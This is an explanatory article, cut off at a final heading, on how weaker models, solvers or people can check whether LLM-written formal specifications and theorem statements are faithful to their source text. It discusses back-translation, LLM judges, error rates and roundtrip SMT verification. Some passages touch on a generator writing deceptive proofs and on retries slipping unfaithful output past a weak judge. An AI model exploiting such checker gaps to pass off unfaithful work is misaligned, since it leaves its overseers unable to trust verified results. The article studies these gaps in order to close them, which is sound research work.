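# Checking machine-written formalizations with models weaker than the generator

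## What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Autoformalization is the use of a computer to translate ordinary language, such as a textbook theorem or a software requirement, into formal statements that a machine can reason about. Large language models now do most of this translation. A proof checker can then confirm with near certainty that a given proof of a statement is correct, but it can't confirm that the statement means what the original prose meant.

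The *source text* is the requirement or theorem in ordinary language. A *formalization* is the formal statement that a model, the *generator*, writes to express it. A formalization is *faithful* if it has the same meaning as its source text. A *checker* accepts formalizations as faithful or rejects them, and may be a model, a program, a person or some combination. It differs from a proof checker, which checks proofs rather than meanings.

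### Formal statements and the programs that handle them

A formal language has a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are expressions, a semantics that gives each expression one exact meaning, and rules for deriving new expressions from old ones. English has none of these in a strict form. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) therefore defines formalization relative to a criterion E, which determines when an informal and a formal expression mean the same thing. Because E involves the meaning of informal language, it is hard even to specify, so the paper adds a second criterion, V, which is a computable approximation to E. Any automatic test of faithfulness is a proposal for V and should be judged by how far it departs from E.

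Lean is a proof assistant. A person or a model writes a statement and a proof, and the computer checks the proof. According to the Lean reference manual, a small kernel does this checking and nothing else. Lean also has extensive automation to help find proofs, but the kernel checks every proof it produces, so a bug in the automation cannot get a bad proof accepted.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver needs no written proof. It looks for values of a formula's variables that make the formula true. According to SMT-LIB, the initiative that maintains a common language and benchmark library for these solvers, their specialised methods for each background theory, such as arithmetic or arrays, make them more efficient in practice than general-purpose theorem provers. Documentation for the Z3 solver lists three possible answers, which are satisfiable, unsatisfiable, and unknown if the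 solver runs out of time or resources. To prove a claim, a user gives the solver the claim's negation. The claim always holds if no values satisfy the negation, and any values that do satisfy it are a counterexample.

Dafny is a programming language that uses a solver to check code. The programmer annotates each piece of code with a precondition, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when it returns. According to the beginner's guide to Dafny, the tool then generates a proof that the code matches these annotations, assuming the annotations are correct.

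*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) divides formal verification into three jobs: building a mathematical model of the program, writing a specification of what the program should do, and proving that the model satisfies the specification. Existing tools largely automate the modelling and the proving, but a human expert has traditionally written the specification and made sure that it captures the intended behaviour. When a language model writes the specification instead, it takes over the only one of the three jobs that no tool supports.

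### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a program must sort a list, but its specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program which ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has nothing to be out of order. A verifier will produce a valid proof that the program meets its specification, even though the program does not sort the list.

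A specification that requires only sorted output is too weak, because a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it. The definition of "sorted" in *Insertion Sort*, a chapter on verified programming in the textbook Software Foundations, correctly counts the empty list as sorted. The chapter's specification adds the missing condition that the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same items the same number of times.

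People also leave this condition out, sometimes because they cannot prove it. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes a student project in which nine groups had to verify two sorting algorithms. The permutation condition gave them the most trouble, but every group without contradictory contracts proved the weaker property that the output was *some* sorted list. Other groups had changed their contracts without understanding them and ended up with preconditions that no program state could satisfy. Their routines also verified, because the verifier checks only executions that start in a state satisfying the precondition, and there were none. A formal statement that holds for a trivial reason like this is a *vacuous statement*.

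A better verifier still can't tell whether a formalization is faithful to its source text, because the source text is not among its inputs. A proof connects a program to a specification, or a theorem to a set of axioms. If the source text changes from "sort the list" to "return an empty list" while the specification and the code stay the same, the proof remains valid. In the Dafny part of Amster and colleagues' benchmark, all 182 defective examples pass verification. The benchmark required them to pass, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, but it does show that passing verification doesn't rule out these defects.

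The Lean manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem statement means, and it describes increasingly strict checks for the first question. The simplest check is to look at the marks that appear beside a proved theorem in the editor. For stricter checks, the user lists the axioms on which the proof depends or replays the stored proof through the kernel. The strictest check is for proofs from a possibly malicious source, which in the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and a separate tool rebuilds the submitted proof in a sandbox and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. All these checks assume that the statement matches its intended meaning. The strictest one gives strong protection against a generator that writes a deceptive proof, but if the generator also wrote the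 statement, there is no trusted statement to compare with.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) sorts unfaithful formalizations of mathematics by truth value. Error induction turns a valid source text into a false formal statement, and silent correction turns an invalid source text into a true one. Semantic drift covers any other departure from the source text. Silent correction is the worst of these for anyone who relies on proofs, because the proof checker accepts the proof, which then seems to confirm an argument that was wrong.

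*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns the steps of students' proofs into Lean statements, and its repair loop can make those statements unfaithful. In one example, a student leaves out a transpose, so the dimensions of two multiplied matrices do not match, and the faithful formalization does not compile. The repair loop, which revises the statement until it compiles, puts the transpose back, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it is wrong. Experts judged the formalizations of 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithful, against 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Unfaithful formalizations were therefore about ten times as common where the student had made a mistake, which is where a check matters most. In the transpose example, requiring the statement to compile helped cause the infidelity, which lends some support to the claim by Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in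 *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, that autoformalization requires more than compilation.

A copy of the sorting chapter hosted by Princeton University quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis, "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The chapter recommends stating the specification in two different ways and proving the two equivalent. This builds confidence, though both statements can still contain the same mistake.

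### One requirement, three candidates

A smaller example than sorting is enough to compare the different checks. The source text is "return the largest element of a non-empty list of integers". In the three candidate formalizations below, the list is x₁, …, xₙ, with n at least 1, and the result is m.

| Candidate | What it requires of the result m | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| A | m ≥ xᵢ for every i | No, too weak |
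| B | m ≥ xᵢ for every i, and m = xᵢ for some i | Yes |
| C | m = xᵢ for some i, and m > xᵢ for every i | No, impossible |

Candidate A requires the result to be at least every element. A correct program satisfies this, but so does one that returns the largest element plus one. Candidate B also requires the result to be in the list, which leaves exactly one possible value. Sun and colleagues use Candidate B's contract, for an array, as their worked example in Dafny.

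Candidate C requires the result to be in the list and strictly greater than every element, so it would have to be greater than itself. This mistake is easy to make because "largest" suggests "greater than all the others", and "others" is then left out of the formal statement.

A verifier can prove a correct program against candidate A without revealing that the specification is too weak. It cannot prove any terminating program against candidate C, so an attempt to implement it soon fails. But Dafny lets the caller of a method assume the method's postcondition, so anyone who reasons from candidate C before an implementation exists can derive any conclusion.

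Weak contracts of the A type appear in teaching material because they look reasonable. A course file from the University of Maryland has a method that should return two numbers in order, but its postcondition requires only that the first be no greater than the second. A method that always returns 0 and 42 satisfies that postcondition. As in the step from A to B, the fix is to relate the results to the inputs.

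### Three senses of "weaker than the generator"

If the generator is the strongest model available, whoever or whatever checks its formalizations will be weaker in some sense. "Weaker" can describe three different situations.

The model that checks a formalization may be smaller or less able than the generator. It reads both English and Lean, as the generator does, but makes more mistakes. Running it many times takes little compute, and people may have studied it for longer. Being smaller doesn't make it easier to inspect, since nobody can trace its verdict through its weights to a reason.

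The checker may also be a program with fixed rules, such as an SMT solver. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes another example, rule-based translators that parse sentences with hand-written grammar rules and convert the resulting trees into formal code. A solver is weaker than a language model in that it cannot read free prose, though it may settle in a second a logical question that the model gets wrong. A person can also read the solver's rules and audit its steps.

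The remaining case is a person who cannot write the formal language. A hospital pharmacist may know exactly when a pump should refuse a dose but be unable to write the formalization or read it unaided. Yet she has better evidence than any model on the most important question, whether the formalization matches the requirement, because the requirement is hers. The Princeton copy of the sorting chapter likewise describes the specification as an informal requirement in someone's mind. A tool might get around the language barrier by translating the formalization into ordinary language or by asking her to judge a concrete case that a solver has found.

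Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others. If a small model catches 90% of bad formalizations in an experiment, we learn nothing about what the pharmacist would catch, and very little about whether anyone could inspect the small model's reasons.

### Is reading easier than writing?

All such arrangements rest on the hope that judging a formalization takes less ability than producing it. This hope has some basis. A model writing candidate B in Lean must know the syntax and the names in the library and choose among several ways of representing a list, while a model reading it only needs to follow what is already there. Weng and colleagues add that a formal statement always contains enough information to infer the informal one, while the informal one often omits details that the formal one must specify. There is also some evidence from a 2022 finding by Wu and colleagues, recounted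 by Amster and colleagues, that Codex, an OpenAI model for code, translated statements of the proof assistant Isabelle into English far more reliably than it translated English into Isabelle.

But that finding compares one model with itself. Here, a strong model writes and a weaker one reads, and the strong model may use definitions that the weaker one does not understand. The Lean manual advises anyone in doubt about a theorem's meaning to investigate both the statement and all the definitions it refers to, paying particular attention to custom notation. Even a one-line statement can therefore require a lot of reading.

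A reader can also understand a statement without noticing what it lacks. Everything candidate A says is true of the largest element, so a reader who understands it perfectly may still approve it. Its fault is a missing condition, and to notice that, the reader must already have some idea of what a complete statement would contain. Knowing the source text does not reliably help. Amster and colleagues argue that reading "sort a list" biases a model towards judging that the specification describes sorting. They showed a model both the requirement and the contract for textbook-sized Dafny programs and asked only whether the two agreed. The model rejected 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the mismatches that the benchmark's makers had created by altering the requirement.

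The claim that reading is easier than writing is a hypothesis. It may hold for short contracts but not for research mathematics, or for spotting a wrong constant but not a missing condition. Only measurement can settle it, and that measurement has to count two kinds of mistake.

### Two error rates, and what remains after a check

A checker's *false acceptance rate* is the share of unfaithful formalizations that it accepts, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of faithful formalizations that it rejects. A user wants to know the share of *accepted* formalizations that are unfaithful, which depends on both rates and on how often the generator produces unfaithful formalizations.

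Take 1,000 formalizations, of which 10% are unfaithful, and a checker that accepts 90% of faithful formalizations and 10% of unfaithful ones. It accepts 810 of the 900 faithful ones and 10 of the 100 unfaithful ones. That makes 820 acceptances, 10 of them wrong, or about 1.2%. In general, with p for the share of unfaithful formalizations before the check, a for the false acceptance rate and r for the false rejection rate, the share of accepted formalizations that are unfaithful is

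p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

A check with these error rates cuts the share of wrong formalizations from 10% to 1.2% among those it accepts, which is a large gain from a mediocre checker. But it also rejects 180 formalizations, half of which were correct.

The share of unfaithful formalizations that remains after checking depends heavily on the starting share, which varies between settings. Experts judged about 3.5% of the steps in *LeanSide* unfaithful, and the same checker would bring that down to 0.4%. Errors were more common in a benchmark for verified code generation that Amster and colleagues cite. When its makers reviewed their specifications manually, they judged roughly 10% to be too weak and another 17% or so to be bad translations. The same checker would reduce that combined share from roughly 27% to 3.9%.

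Many papers combine the two error rates into one score. Amster and colleagues report macro recall, the average of the share of faithful formalizations accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. The checker in the calculation scores 90%, but checkers with that score can differ in how many unfaithful formalizations they accept. If 10% of formalizations are unfaithful, a checker that accepts every faithful one and a fifth of the unfaithful ones scores 90%, and 2.2% of the formalizations it accepts are unfaithful. A checker that rejects a fifth of the faithful formalizations and every unfaithful one also scores 90%, but accepts no unfaithful ones. Anyone relying on the accepted formalizations therefore needs to know the false acceptance rate. *The Faithfulness Gap*, a workshop paper by Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), reports that a model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the unfaithful statements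 in its benchmark, a false acceptance rate of 36.7%. If 10% of formalizations are unfaithful, at least 3.9% of those such a judge accepts will be unfaithful, even if it never rejects a faithful one.

This arithmetic assumes that the false acceptance rate stays fixed when the generator changes, but it might not. A stronger generator should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, because the crude ones disappear first. Suppose a new generator halves the share of unfaithful formalizations from 10% to 5%, but the same checker now accepts 30% of the unfaithful ones instead of 10%. The share of unfaithful formalizations among those accepted then rises from 1.2% to 1.7%.

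## Translating the formalization back into prose

The back-translation check compares two English texts, instead of the usual comparison between English and a formal language. One model, the *informalizer*, describes the formalization in prose without seeing the source text. Another model, the *judge*, compares this description, the *back-translation*, with the source text and decides whether the two mean the same thing. Most of the evidence about back-translation comes from comparing it with a simpler alternative, the *direct judge*, which is a single model that reads the source text and the formalization together.

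Amster and colleagues built their tool claimcheck around this check. Its informalizer receives the formalization and any definitions it needs, then describes the preconditions, guarantee and scope. Its judge returns a verdict and names any discrepancy. In one example, a Dafny method was meant to remove the first element of an array, but its contract required the result to equal a slice that leaves out the last element. The informalizer wrote that the result contained all elements except the last, and the judge rejected the contract because it removed an element from the wrong end.

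### The missing clause in candidate A

The judge could see the array contract's wrong detail in the back-translation. Candidate A's only flaw is a missing condition, and an accurate back-translation of it would be "the result is at least as large as every element of the list".

To reject candidate A, the judge has to break "the largest element" in the source text into two conditions, being in the list and being at least as large as everything in it. It then has to notice that the back-translation contains only the second condition. A judge that looks only for contradictions will accept candidate A.

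Some tools have the judge look for missing clauses. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, which formalizes requirements for Java methods. Monty's judge lists the clauses of both texts and checks whether each clause has a counterpart in the other text. For candidate A, the clause "is an element of the list" would have no counterpart in the back-translation.

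Matching clauses doesn't help with candidate C. Its accurate back-translation is "the result is an element of the list and is strictly greater than every element of the list". Both conditions seem to have a counterpart in the source text, and the sentence reads like a careful definition of "largest". The judge would have to work out that no number can satisfy both conditions, which requires logical reasoning beyond comparing the two texts.

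### Why the informalizer must not see the source text

An informalizer that had seen the source text might describe candidate A as "returns the largest element", and the judge would then compare the source text with a paraphrase of itself. Amster and colleagues tested this by showing their informalizer the source text. The share of unfaithful formalizations that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the formal language, while the share of faithful ones it accepted held steady or rose.

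An informalizer that cannot see the source text may still see hints about the intended meaning. The informalizer in claimcheck reads the method's declaration, and in the array example the method's name is `remove_front`. Monty's informalizer reads the surrounding Java code as well as the assertion. A model that sees a method called `maxArray` can guess what its contract should require, and may correct candidate A's error in its prose. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code from a contract, they replaced the method's name with "foo", and the same could be done for an informalizer.

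Even without a descriptive name, a model summarising a contract can add a condition that the contract lacks. In Sun and colleagues' example, GPT-4 summarised candidate B's contract by writing that the method "returns the maximum value" and then listing the two conditions. This summary is correct for candidate B. The same summary of candidate A would add the missing condition, and the judge would have no way to know.

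The informalizer can also describe a construct so loosely that the description no longer shows the error. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Java method that inserts an element into a list. After the call, the value at the chosen index should be the inserted element. One candidate assertion compares the two values in a way that fails when the inserted element is null. The informalizer was instructed to preserve null cases, but it wrote only that the element at that index "equals the inserted element". That would also describe a correct assertion, and the judge gave it a perfect score.

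A similar problem can arise in mathematics. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) includes a Lean statement in which a model mistranslated "the sum of the first n terms". The source text numbers the terms from 1, but the formal sum runs from index 0 to n − 1. An informalizer could reasonably describe this as "the sum of the first n terms", matching the source word for word. The judge would see the error only if the description wrote out the indices. In the paper's other example, a model put the theorem's conclusion among its assumptions. This error is much easier to catch by back-translation, because any complete description would state the same claim twice.

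One remedy is to make the informalizer work through the formalization part by part. *SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) does this for assertions about hardware designs, requiring the informalizer to identify the clock event, condition, timing operator and consequence before combining them into a description. A formal verification tool had proved 152 of the generated assertions, and the judge labelled 46 of these as contradicting the specification. The judge is also a model, so its labels may be wrong. It labelled another 23 assertions as supported although the verification tool had found counterexamples to them, and Imperial and Zheng treat those labels as mistakes.

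### From Codex to a score of 97%

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu et al., 2022) found that Codex was better at translating Isabelle into prose than prose into Isabelle. Codex described 29 of 38 expert-selected theorems, lemmas and definitions (76%) more or less correctly, while its success rate in the other direction was 25%. The paper proposed back-translation mainly as a way to create training data. An informalizer used as a check would itself be a serious source of error if it misdescribed a quarter of what it read.

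Ying and colleagues used back-translation to filter Lean Workbook, a large collection of mathematics problems they formalized in Lean in 2024. According to Amster and colleagues, Ying's team had each formal statement translated back into English, then asked a model whether the two English texts posed the same problem. *FMC* (2025) applies a similar filter to competition problems. When a statement fails, the *FMC* pipeline puts the reason into a revised prompt and the generator tries again.

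*Herald* (2024) used the Lean Workbook pipeline to measure a generator's accuracy. A small model, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, wrote the back-translations, and DeepSeek Chat v2.5 compared them with the source texts. The generator had 128 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt compiled and passed the comparison. The paper warned that the pipeline was not perfectly accurate, but described it as commonly used and one of the few practical ways to evaluate formalizations at scale.

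Herald's reported accuracy on miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, was 97%. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, reproduced the pipeline and also got 97%, but when they checked the translations by hand, only 67% were correct. If both percentages refer to the same problems, 33 of every 100 problems had unfaithful translations and the pipeline accepted at least 30 of those, a false acceptance rate per problem of at least about 91%.

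The 128 attempts may explain much of this. Suppose a generator gets a problem wrong every time, and the judge wrongly accepts each unfaithful formalization with an independent probability of 5%. The chance that at least one of 128 gets through is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, it is still 72%. The true effect is probably smaller, because a generator tends to repeat its mistakes and a judge tends to repeat its verdicts. But even a judge that rarely accepts an unfaithful formalization can be very likely to let one through if the generator keeps trying until something passes. *FMC* carries the same risk, because it also retries after failures.

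*AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing research mathematics, still uses back-translation in its evaluation. Two frontier models compare the back-translations with the source text. They also compare the Lean statements with a reference formalization, so the evaluation doesn't depend on back-translation alone.

### What Clover measured

Sun and colleagues directly tested the effect of repeated attempts. Their tool, Clover, takes a program, its contract and an English description, and runs six checks on whether they agree. Dafny verifies the program against the contract, and the other five each reconstruct one of the three from another and compare the result with the original. In the back-translation check, GPT-4 describes the contract up to three times, and a separate call to GPT-4 looks for a match with the original description.

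Together, the six checks accepted 45 of 60 correct examples, or 52 when each check could run up to ten times and needed to succeed only once. In both cases, they rejected every deliberately incorrect example. On a separate set of Dafny programs, Clover accepted 24 of the 33 it could handle, and all 24 were correct. Of the nine it rejected, six contained mistakes.

The back-translation check did much worse by itself. It accepted all 60 correct examples, but it also accepted many of the incorrect ones.

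| What Sun and colleagues altered | Rejected, one run | Rejected, up to ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| The English description | 42 of 60 (70%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |
| The contract, by weakening it | 24 of 60 (40%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| The contract and the code | 42 of 60 (70%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |

Weakened contracts are the closest match to candidate A, and the check missed 60% of them in a single run. If 10% of formalizations are unfaithful and a checker accepts 60% of those along with every faithful one, 6.3% of the formalizations it accepts are unfaithful. Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge rather than the informalizer. GPT-4 often overlooked information that appeared in only one of the two descriptions, as long as they did not contradict each other. Clover accepted no incorrect examples, but much of that is due to its other checks, particularly those in which Dafny does the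 comparing.

### How claimcheck's makers built their benchmark

Clover's results do not show whether a direct judge would have done better. Amster and colleagues also point out that every correct example in Clover's test is an untouched original, so a judge could accept all of them just by recognising unedited text.

Their own benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a source text and a formalization. The 362 Dafny pairs start from Clover's textbook programs. The rest use problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, with 1,296 formalizations in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq, another proof assistant. They created unfaithful theorem statements by negating correct ones, changing "for all" to "there exists", or, in Lean only, changing a number or switching an inequality between strict and non-strict.

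For Dafny, the benchmark reuses Clover's altered examples. One program should swap two integers. In one altered version, the contract covers only the case where the first integer is zero, and in another it requires both integers to stay unchanged. A third version keeps the correct contract but changes the source text to "Assign the second integer to the first integer". The benchmark counts this pair as unfaithful because the contract guarantees more than the source text requires.

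The dataset also includes faithful formalizations that were edited without changing their meaning, so that a judge can't score well by spotting edits. These controls account for 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs. Typical edits add "and true" to a statement or negate it twice. Dafny or Lean proved each edited version equivalent to its original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the edits were limited to rewrites that are logically valid for any statement.

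Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the back-translations, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. Haiku 4.5 was instructed to ignore structure that carries no meaning, and the judge had a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. Sonnet 4.6 also served as the direct judge, once with a bare question and once with the same list. The version with the list is the fairer comparison because both judges then have the same guidance. The scores are macro recall, which gives faithful and unfaithful pairs equal weight.

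| Check | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation, judge also sees the formalization | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Back-translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Back-translation beats the better direct judge by 4.2 to 6.0 points. Most of the gain comes from accepting faithful formalizations more often, and it appears for both untouched originals and controls.

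On Lean, back-translation scored higher than the direct judge with the list, but the formalizations it accepts are more likely to be unfaithful. It caught 88.4% of the unfaithful statements, while the direct judge caught 95.9%. Together with the scores in the table, these figures imply that back-translation rejected about 13% of the faithful statements and the direct judge about 30%. If 10% of formalizations are unfaithful, about 1.5% of those accepted by back-translation will be unfaithful, compared with about 0.6% for the direct judge. On Dafny, back-translation accepted fewer unfaithful formalizations and also rejected fewer faithful ones.

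Some of the Lean errors the judge missed seem to get lost in the English description. The reported figures imply that when the judge could also see the Lean statement, it caught between 92% and 94% of the unfaithful statements, but it also rejected roughly ten more of every hundred faithful ones. Lean is also the only part of the Putnam material with changed numbers and altered inequalities. An informalizer can easily blur these, although the published averages don't show which errors got through.

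### What the ablations and limits show

Amster and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time. Under an otherwise identical prompt, a judge that compared the source text directly with the formalization scored 2.8 to 6.0 points lower than one that also saw the back-translation, which suggests that the prompt alone does not produce the gain. Letting the informalizer see the source text lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The remaining ablation tested whether the list of harmless rewrites worked as an answer key for the controls. Removing some of the benchmark's rewrites from the list changed the score by at most 0.8 points.

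Many of the errors in the benchmark are easy to catch because 92% of the unfaithful statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq are plain negations of correct ones. A judge that detects a change from "for all" to "it is not the case that for all" may still miss an omitted condition. Lean and Dafny have a better mix of errors, so their results matter more for candidate A.

The labels are not perfect either. The makers proved that the controls keep their meaning, but not that every changed number or inequality alters it, so in rare cases a changed statement may still be equivalent to the original. An earlier version of the experiment gave claimcheck the names of the pairs, which recorded how the makers had built each one. They removed that information and discarded the earlier results.

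All the formalizations are single contracts or single theorem statements, short enough to take in at once. A specification spread over dozens of definitions would need a much longer back-translation, where an omission could more easily go unnoticed. The benchmark also contains only errors that people and programs inserted deliberately, and a strong generator may make different ones.

### Two comparisons on errors that models made

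Yu and colleagues compared back-translation with direct judging on Lean statements that models had written for problems from China's university entrance exam. People labelled the statements, and DeepSeek-V3 did all the informalizing and judging. The back-translation check, which followed Lean Workbook's approach, had an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.85 for the direct judge. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted statements that are faithful, with recall, the share of faithful statements that the checker accepts.

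| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Back-translation had a lower F1 score than the direct judge because it rejected half of the faithful statements. But only 7% of the statements it accepted were unfaithful, against 27% for the direct judge. Since both checked the same material, this implies that back-translation accepted only about a tenth as many unfaithful statements. Anyone willing to discard half of the faithful formalizations would therefore prefer back-translation.

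Yu and colleagues' LeanScorer did better than both. It breaks the source text into assumptions and conclusions and has a model compare each one directly with the formalization. Its success suggests that breaking up the comparison may matter more than translating the formalization first, though this result comes from LeanScorer's own developers. Yousefzadeh, who helped expose the 97% score, also co-wrote *Mathesis*, so the two critical results come from overlapping groups.

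Liu and colleagues had models write several candidate assertions for each of 541 requirements for Java methods and compared ways of scoring the candidates. They measured AUC, the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen faithful formalization a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With the open model gpt-oss-120B, a direct judge reached 0.622 and a plain back-translation check reached 0.610. Monty's full method, which matches clauses and tells the judge about the surrounding code, reached 0.659.

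These results are all weak. The direct judge had information about the surrounding code that the plain back-translation check lacked, so the small gap between those two means little. Without that information, matching clauses reached only 0.618. The fairest comparison is between Monty's full method and the direct judge, where back-translation has a modest advantage.

The methods also rank differently on different parts of the test. On 20 tasks with deliberately faulty Java code, Monty's method scored 0.510, hardly better than guessing. On 39 requirements that a person had written, a back-translation check that tested whether each text implied the other scored 0.737, well ahead of both the direct judge and Monty's method. With so few tasks, different results on a handful of candidates could change the ranking.

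### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that claimcheck's errors are planted, while the other two studies use errors that models made. If the models' errors are subtler, they should be harder to catch, which may help explain why every method in Liu and colleagues' test did poorly. But that can't explain back-translation's low score in *Mathesis*, because it caught the unfaithful statements very well and made its mistakes on the faithful ones.

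A better explanation for *Mathesis* is how the judge treats harmless differences. A faithful Lean statement often spells out details that the source text leaves unstated, such as the domain of a function. A literal back-translation includes those details, and a strict judge may take them for additions. In an earlier version of Liu and colleagues' Monty, the judge had this problem and was too sensitive to phrasing. They now allow reasonable additions, such as explicit bounds. Amster and colleagues gave their judge a list of harmless rewrites and dropped an earlier instruction to be strict and prefer flagging a mismatch.

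The direct judges also erred in opposite directions. Amster and colleagues argue for hiding the source text because a direct judge that has read it will agree too readily. That fits *Mathesis*, where the direct judge accepted every faithful statement and many unfaithful ones. The argument fits claimcheck's main results poorly, because the direct judge with the list mainly erred by disagreeing too readily. That judge rejected about 30% of the faithful Lean statements and missed only 4% of the unfaithful ones. The ablation shows that keeping the informalizer blind helps, but this is probably not the main reason claimcheck beats a direct judge on Lean.

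The formal language seems to matter less. The gain over the better direct judge was similar in all four of claimcheck's languages, including Lean, the language used for the *Mathesis* result. The choice of judge is a more serious complication, since claimcheck's advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge Amster and colleagues tried. Running claimcheck with the same prompts and models on the hand-labelled statements from *Mathesis* would help separate the effect of planted errors from the effect of the judge and its instructions.

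## Formalizing the back-translation again and comparing the results

Clover's back-translation check failed mainly at the last step, where GPT-4 overlooked conditions that appeared in only one of two English descriptions. There is no exact procedure for deciding whether two English texts mean the same thing, but many formal languages have one for deciding whether two statements are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) therefore adds one more translation. A model formalizes the source text, back-translates the result and then formalizes the back-translation. An SMT solver then compares the two formalizations, which replaces the model's comparison of English texts.

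Each translation is a separate call to the model, with no shared context. In the last call, the model writes the *re-formalization* from the back-translation alone. If all three translations preserve meaning, the first formalization and the re-formalization will be logically equivalent.

### How the solver compares two formalizations

To test whether two formulas F and G are equivalent, the solver receives the negation of that claim:

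¬(F = G).

Values that make one formula true and the other false are a *distinguishing case*. If no such values exist, the formulas are equivalent.

Given candidates A and B for a list of two numbers, a solver could return x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5 and m = 9, which satisfies A but not B because 9 is not in the list. Differences in form don't affect the result, so a solver doesn't need a list of harmless rewrites like the one Amster and colleagues gave their judge.

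Amrollahi and colleagues used Z3 and report that every query finished in under a second. The final check still ended with "unknown" or an error for seven rules, which they counted as disagreements.

### The vocabulary both formalizations must share

A solver has built-in rules for numbers but none for hunting. If the first formalization of a wildlife rule uses a predicate called `hunts` and the re-formalization uses one called `pursues`, the solver can make one true and the other false, so it will find a difference even if the two predicates were meant to express the same thing.

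To prevent this, Amrollahi and colleagues gave the model a fixed vocabulary in every prompt, close to 200 predicates in all. They drafted part of it by hand from a few pilot rules, had a language model extend it to cover the rest, and revised the result. The wildlife vocabulary includes `hunts`, which relates a person, an animal and a time, and `protected_by_code`, which applies to an animal.

The equivalence check can't detect differences finer than this vocabulary can express. A long list of protected species, for example, becomes a single predicate, so the check can't test whether the list is right. When a rule needs a concept that the vocabulary lacks, the model has to approximate it. If the model uses the same approximation both times, the formalizations will agree.

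The back-translations also tend to repeat the predicates' names word for word. This makes re-formalization easier, because the English already names the symbols to use, but it also means that a wrong predicate in the first formalization is likely to reappear in the second.

Running the loop without an equivalence check tests much less. *ITPEval* (2026) applies the same three translations to 100 miniF2F theorems with five models, but tests only whether a proof assistant accepts the first formalization and the re-formalization. In Lean, both passed in 36 of roughly 490 attempts. The two formalizations in a passing pair may still state different theorems.

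### Diagnosis and repair

If the two formalizations differ, at least one translation changed the meaning, but the solver cannot tell which. The full algorithm uses a language model to find out:

1. The model formalizes the source text, back-translates the result and formalizes the back-translation.
2. The solver checks whether the two formalizations are equivalent. If they are, the algorithm stops and reports success.
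3. If they are not, a diagnosing model reads all four texts. It compares the source text with the first formalization, then the first formalization with the back-translation, then the back-translation with the re-formalization. It stops at the first mismatch and explains it.
4. A further call repairs the translation that the diagnosing model blamed, using the explanation. The model then redoes every later translation.
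5. The algorithm returns to step 2, for at most three rounds of repair.

The explanation may mention only the input and output of the blamed translation. A call that repairs the re-formalization therefore receives none of the first formalization and cannot copy it. The diagnosing model also does not receive the solver's distinguishing case, although that case would show exactly where the formalizations differ.

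### Agreement on Texas law

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the loop on 150 traffic rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 hunting and fishing rules from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. They ran it once with Claude Opus 4.6 and once with GPT-5.2, which failed to produce a formalization for one wildlife rule. They compared diagnosis-guided repair with two simpler methods: repairing a randomly chosen translation and starting again from the source text.

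| Rules and model | No repair | Random repair | Starting again | Diagnosis by the same model | Diagnosis by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | same |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | same |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

The percentages are the share of rules for which the solver proved the two formalizations equivalent. Two more runs gave similar counts, except that on the wildlife rules Claude lost its small advantage over starting again.

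For 26 rules, every kind of repair failed with at least one of the models. Some rules needed a predicate that the vocabulary lacked, and the model picked a different substitute each time. In others, the model grouped "and" and "or" differently in the two formalizations, or lost track of a numerical limit that depended on another quantity. When rules had exceptions, the informalizer turned a clause suspending a duty into a positive rule, so the re-formalization had the opposite meaning. This can happen even when the first formalization is faithful.

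### Whether agreement goes with faithfulness

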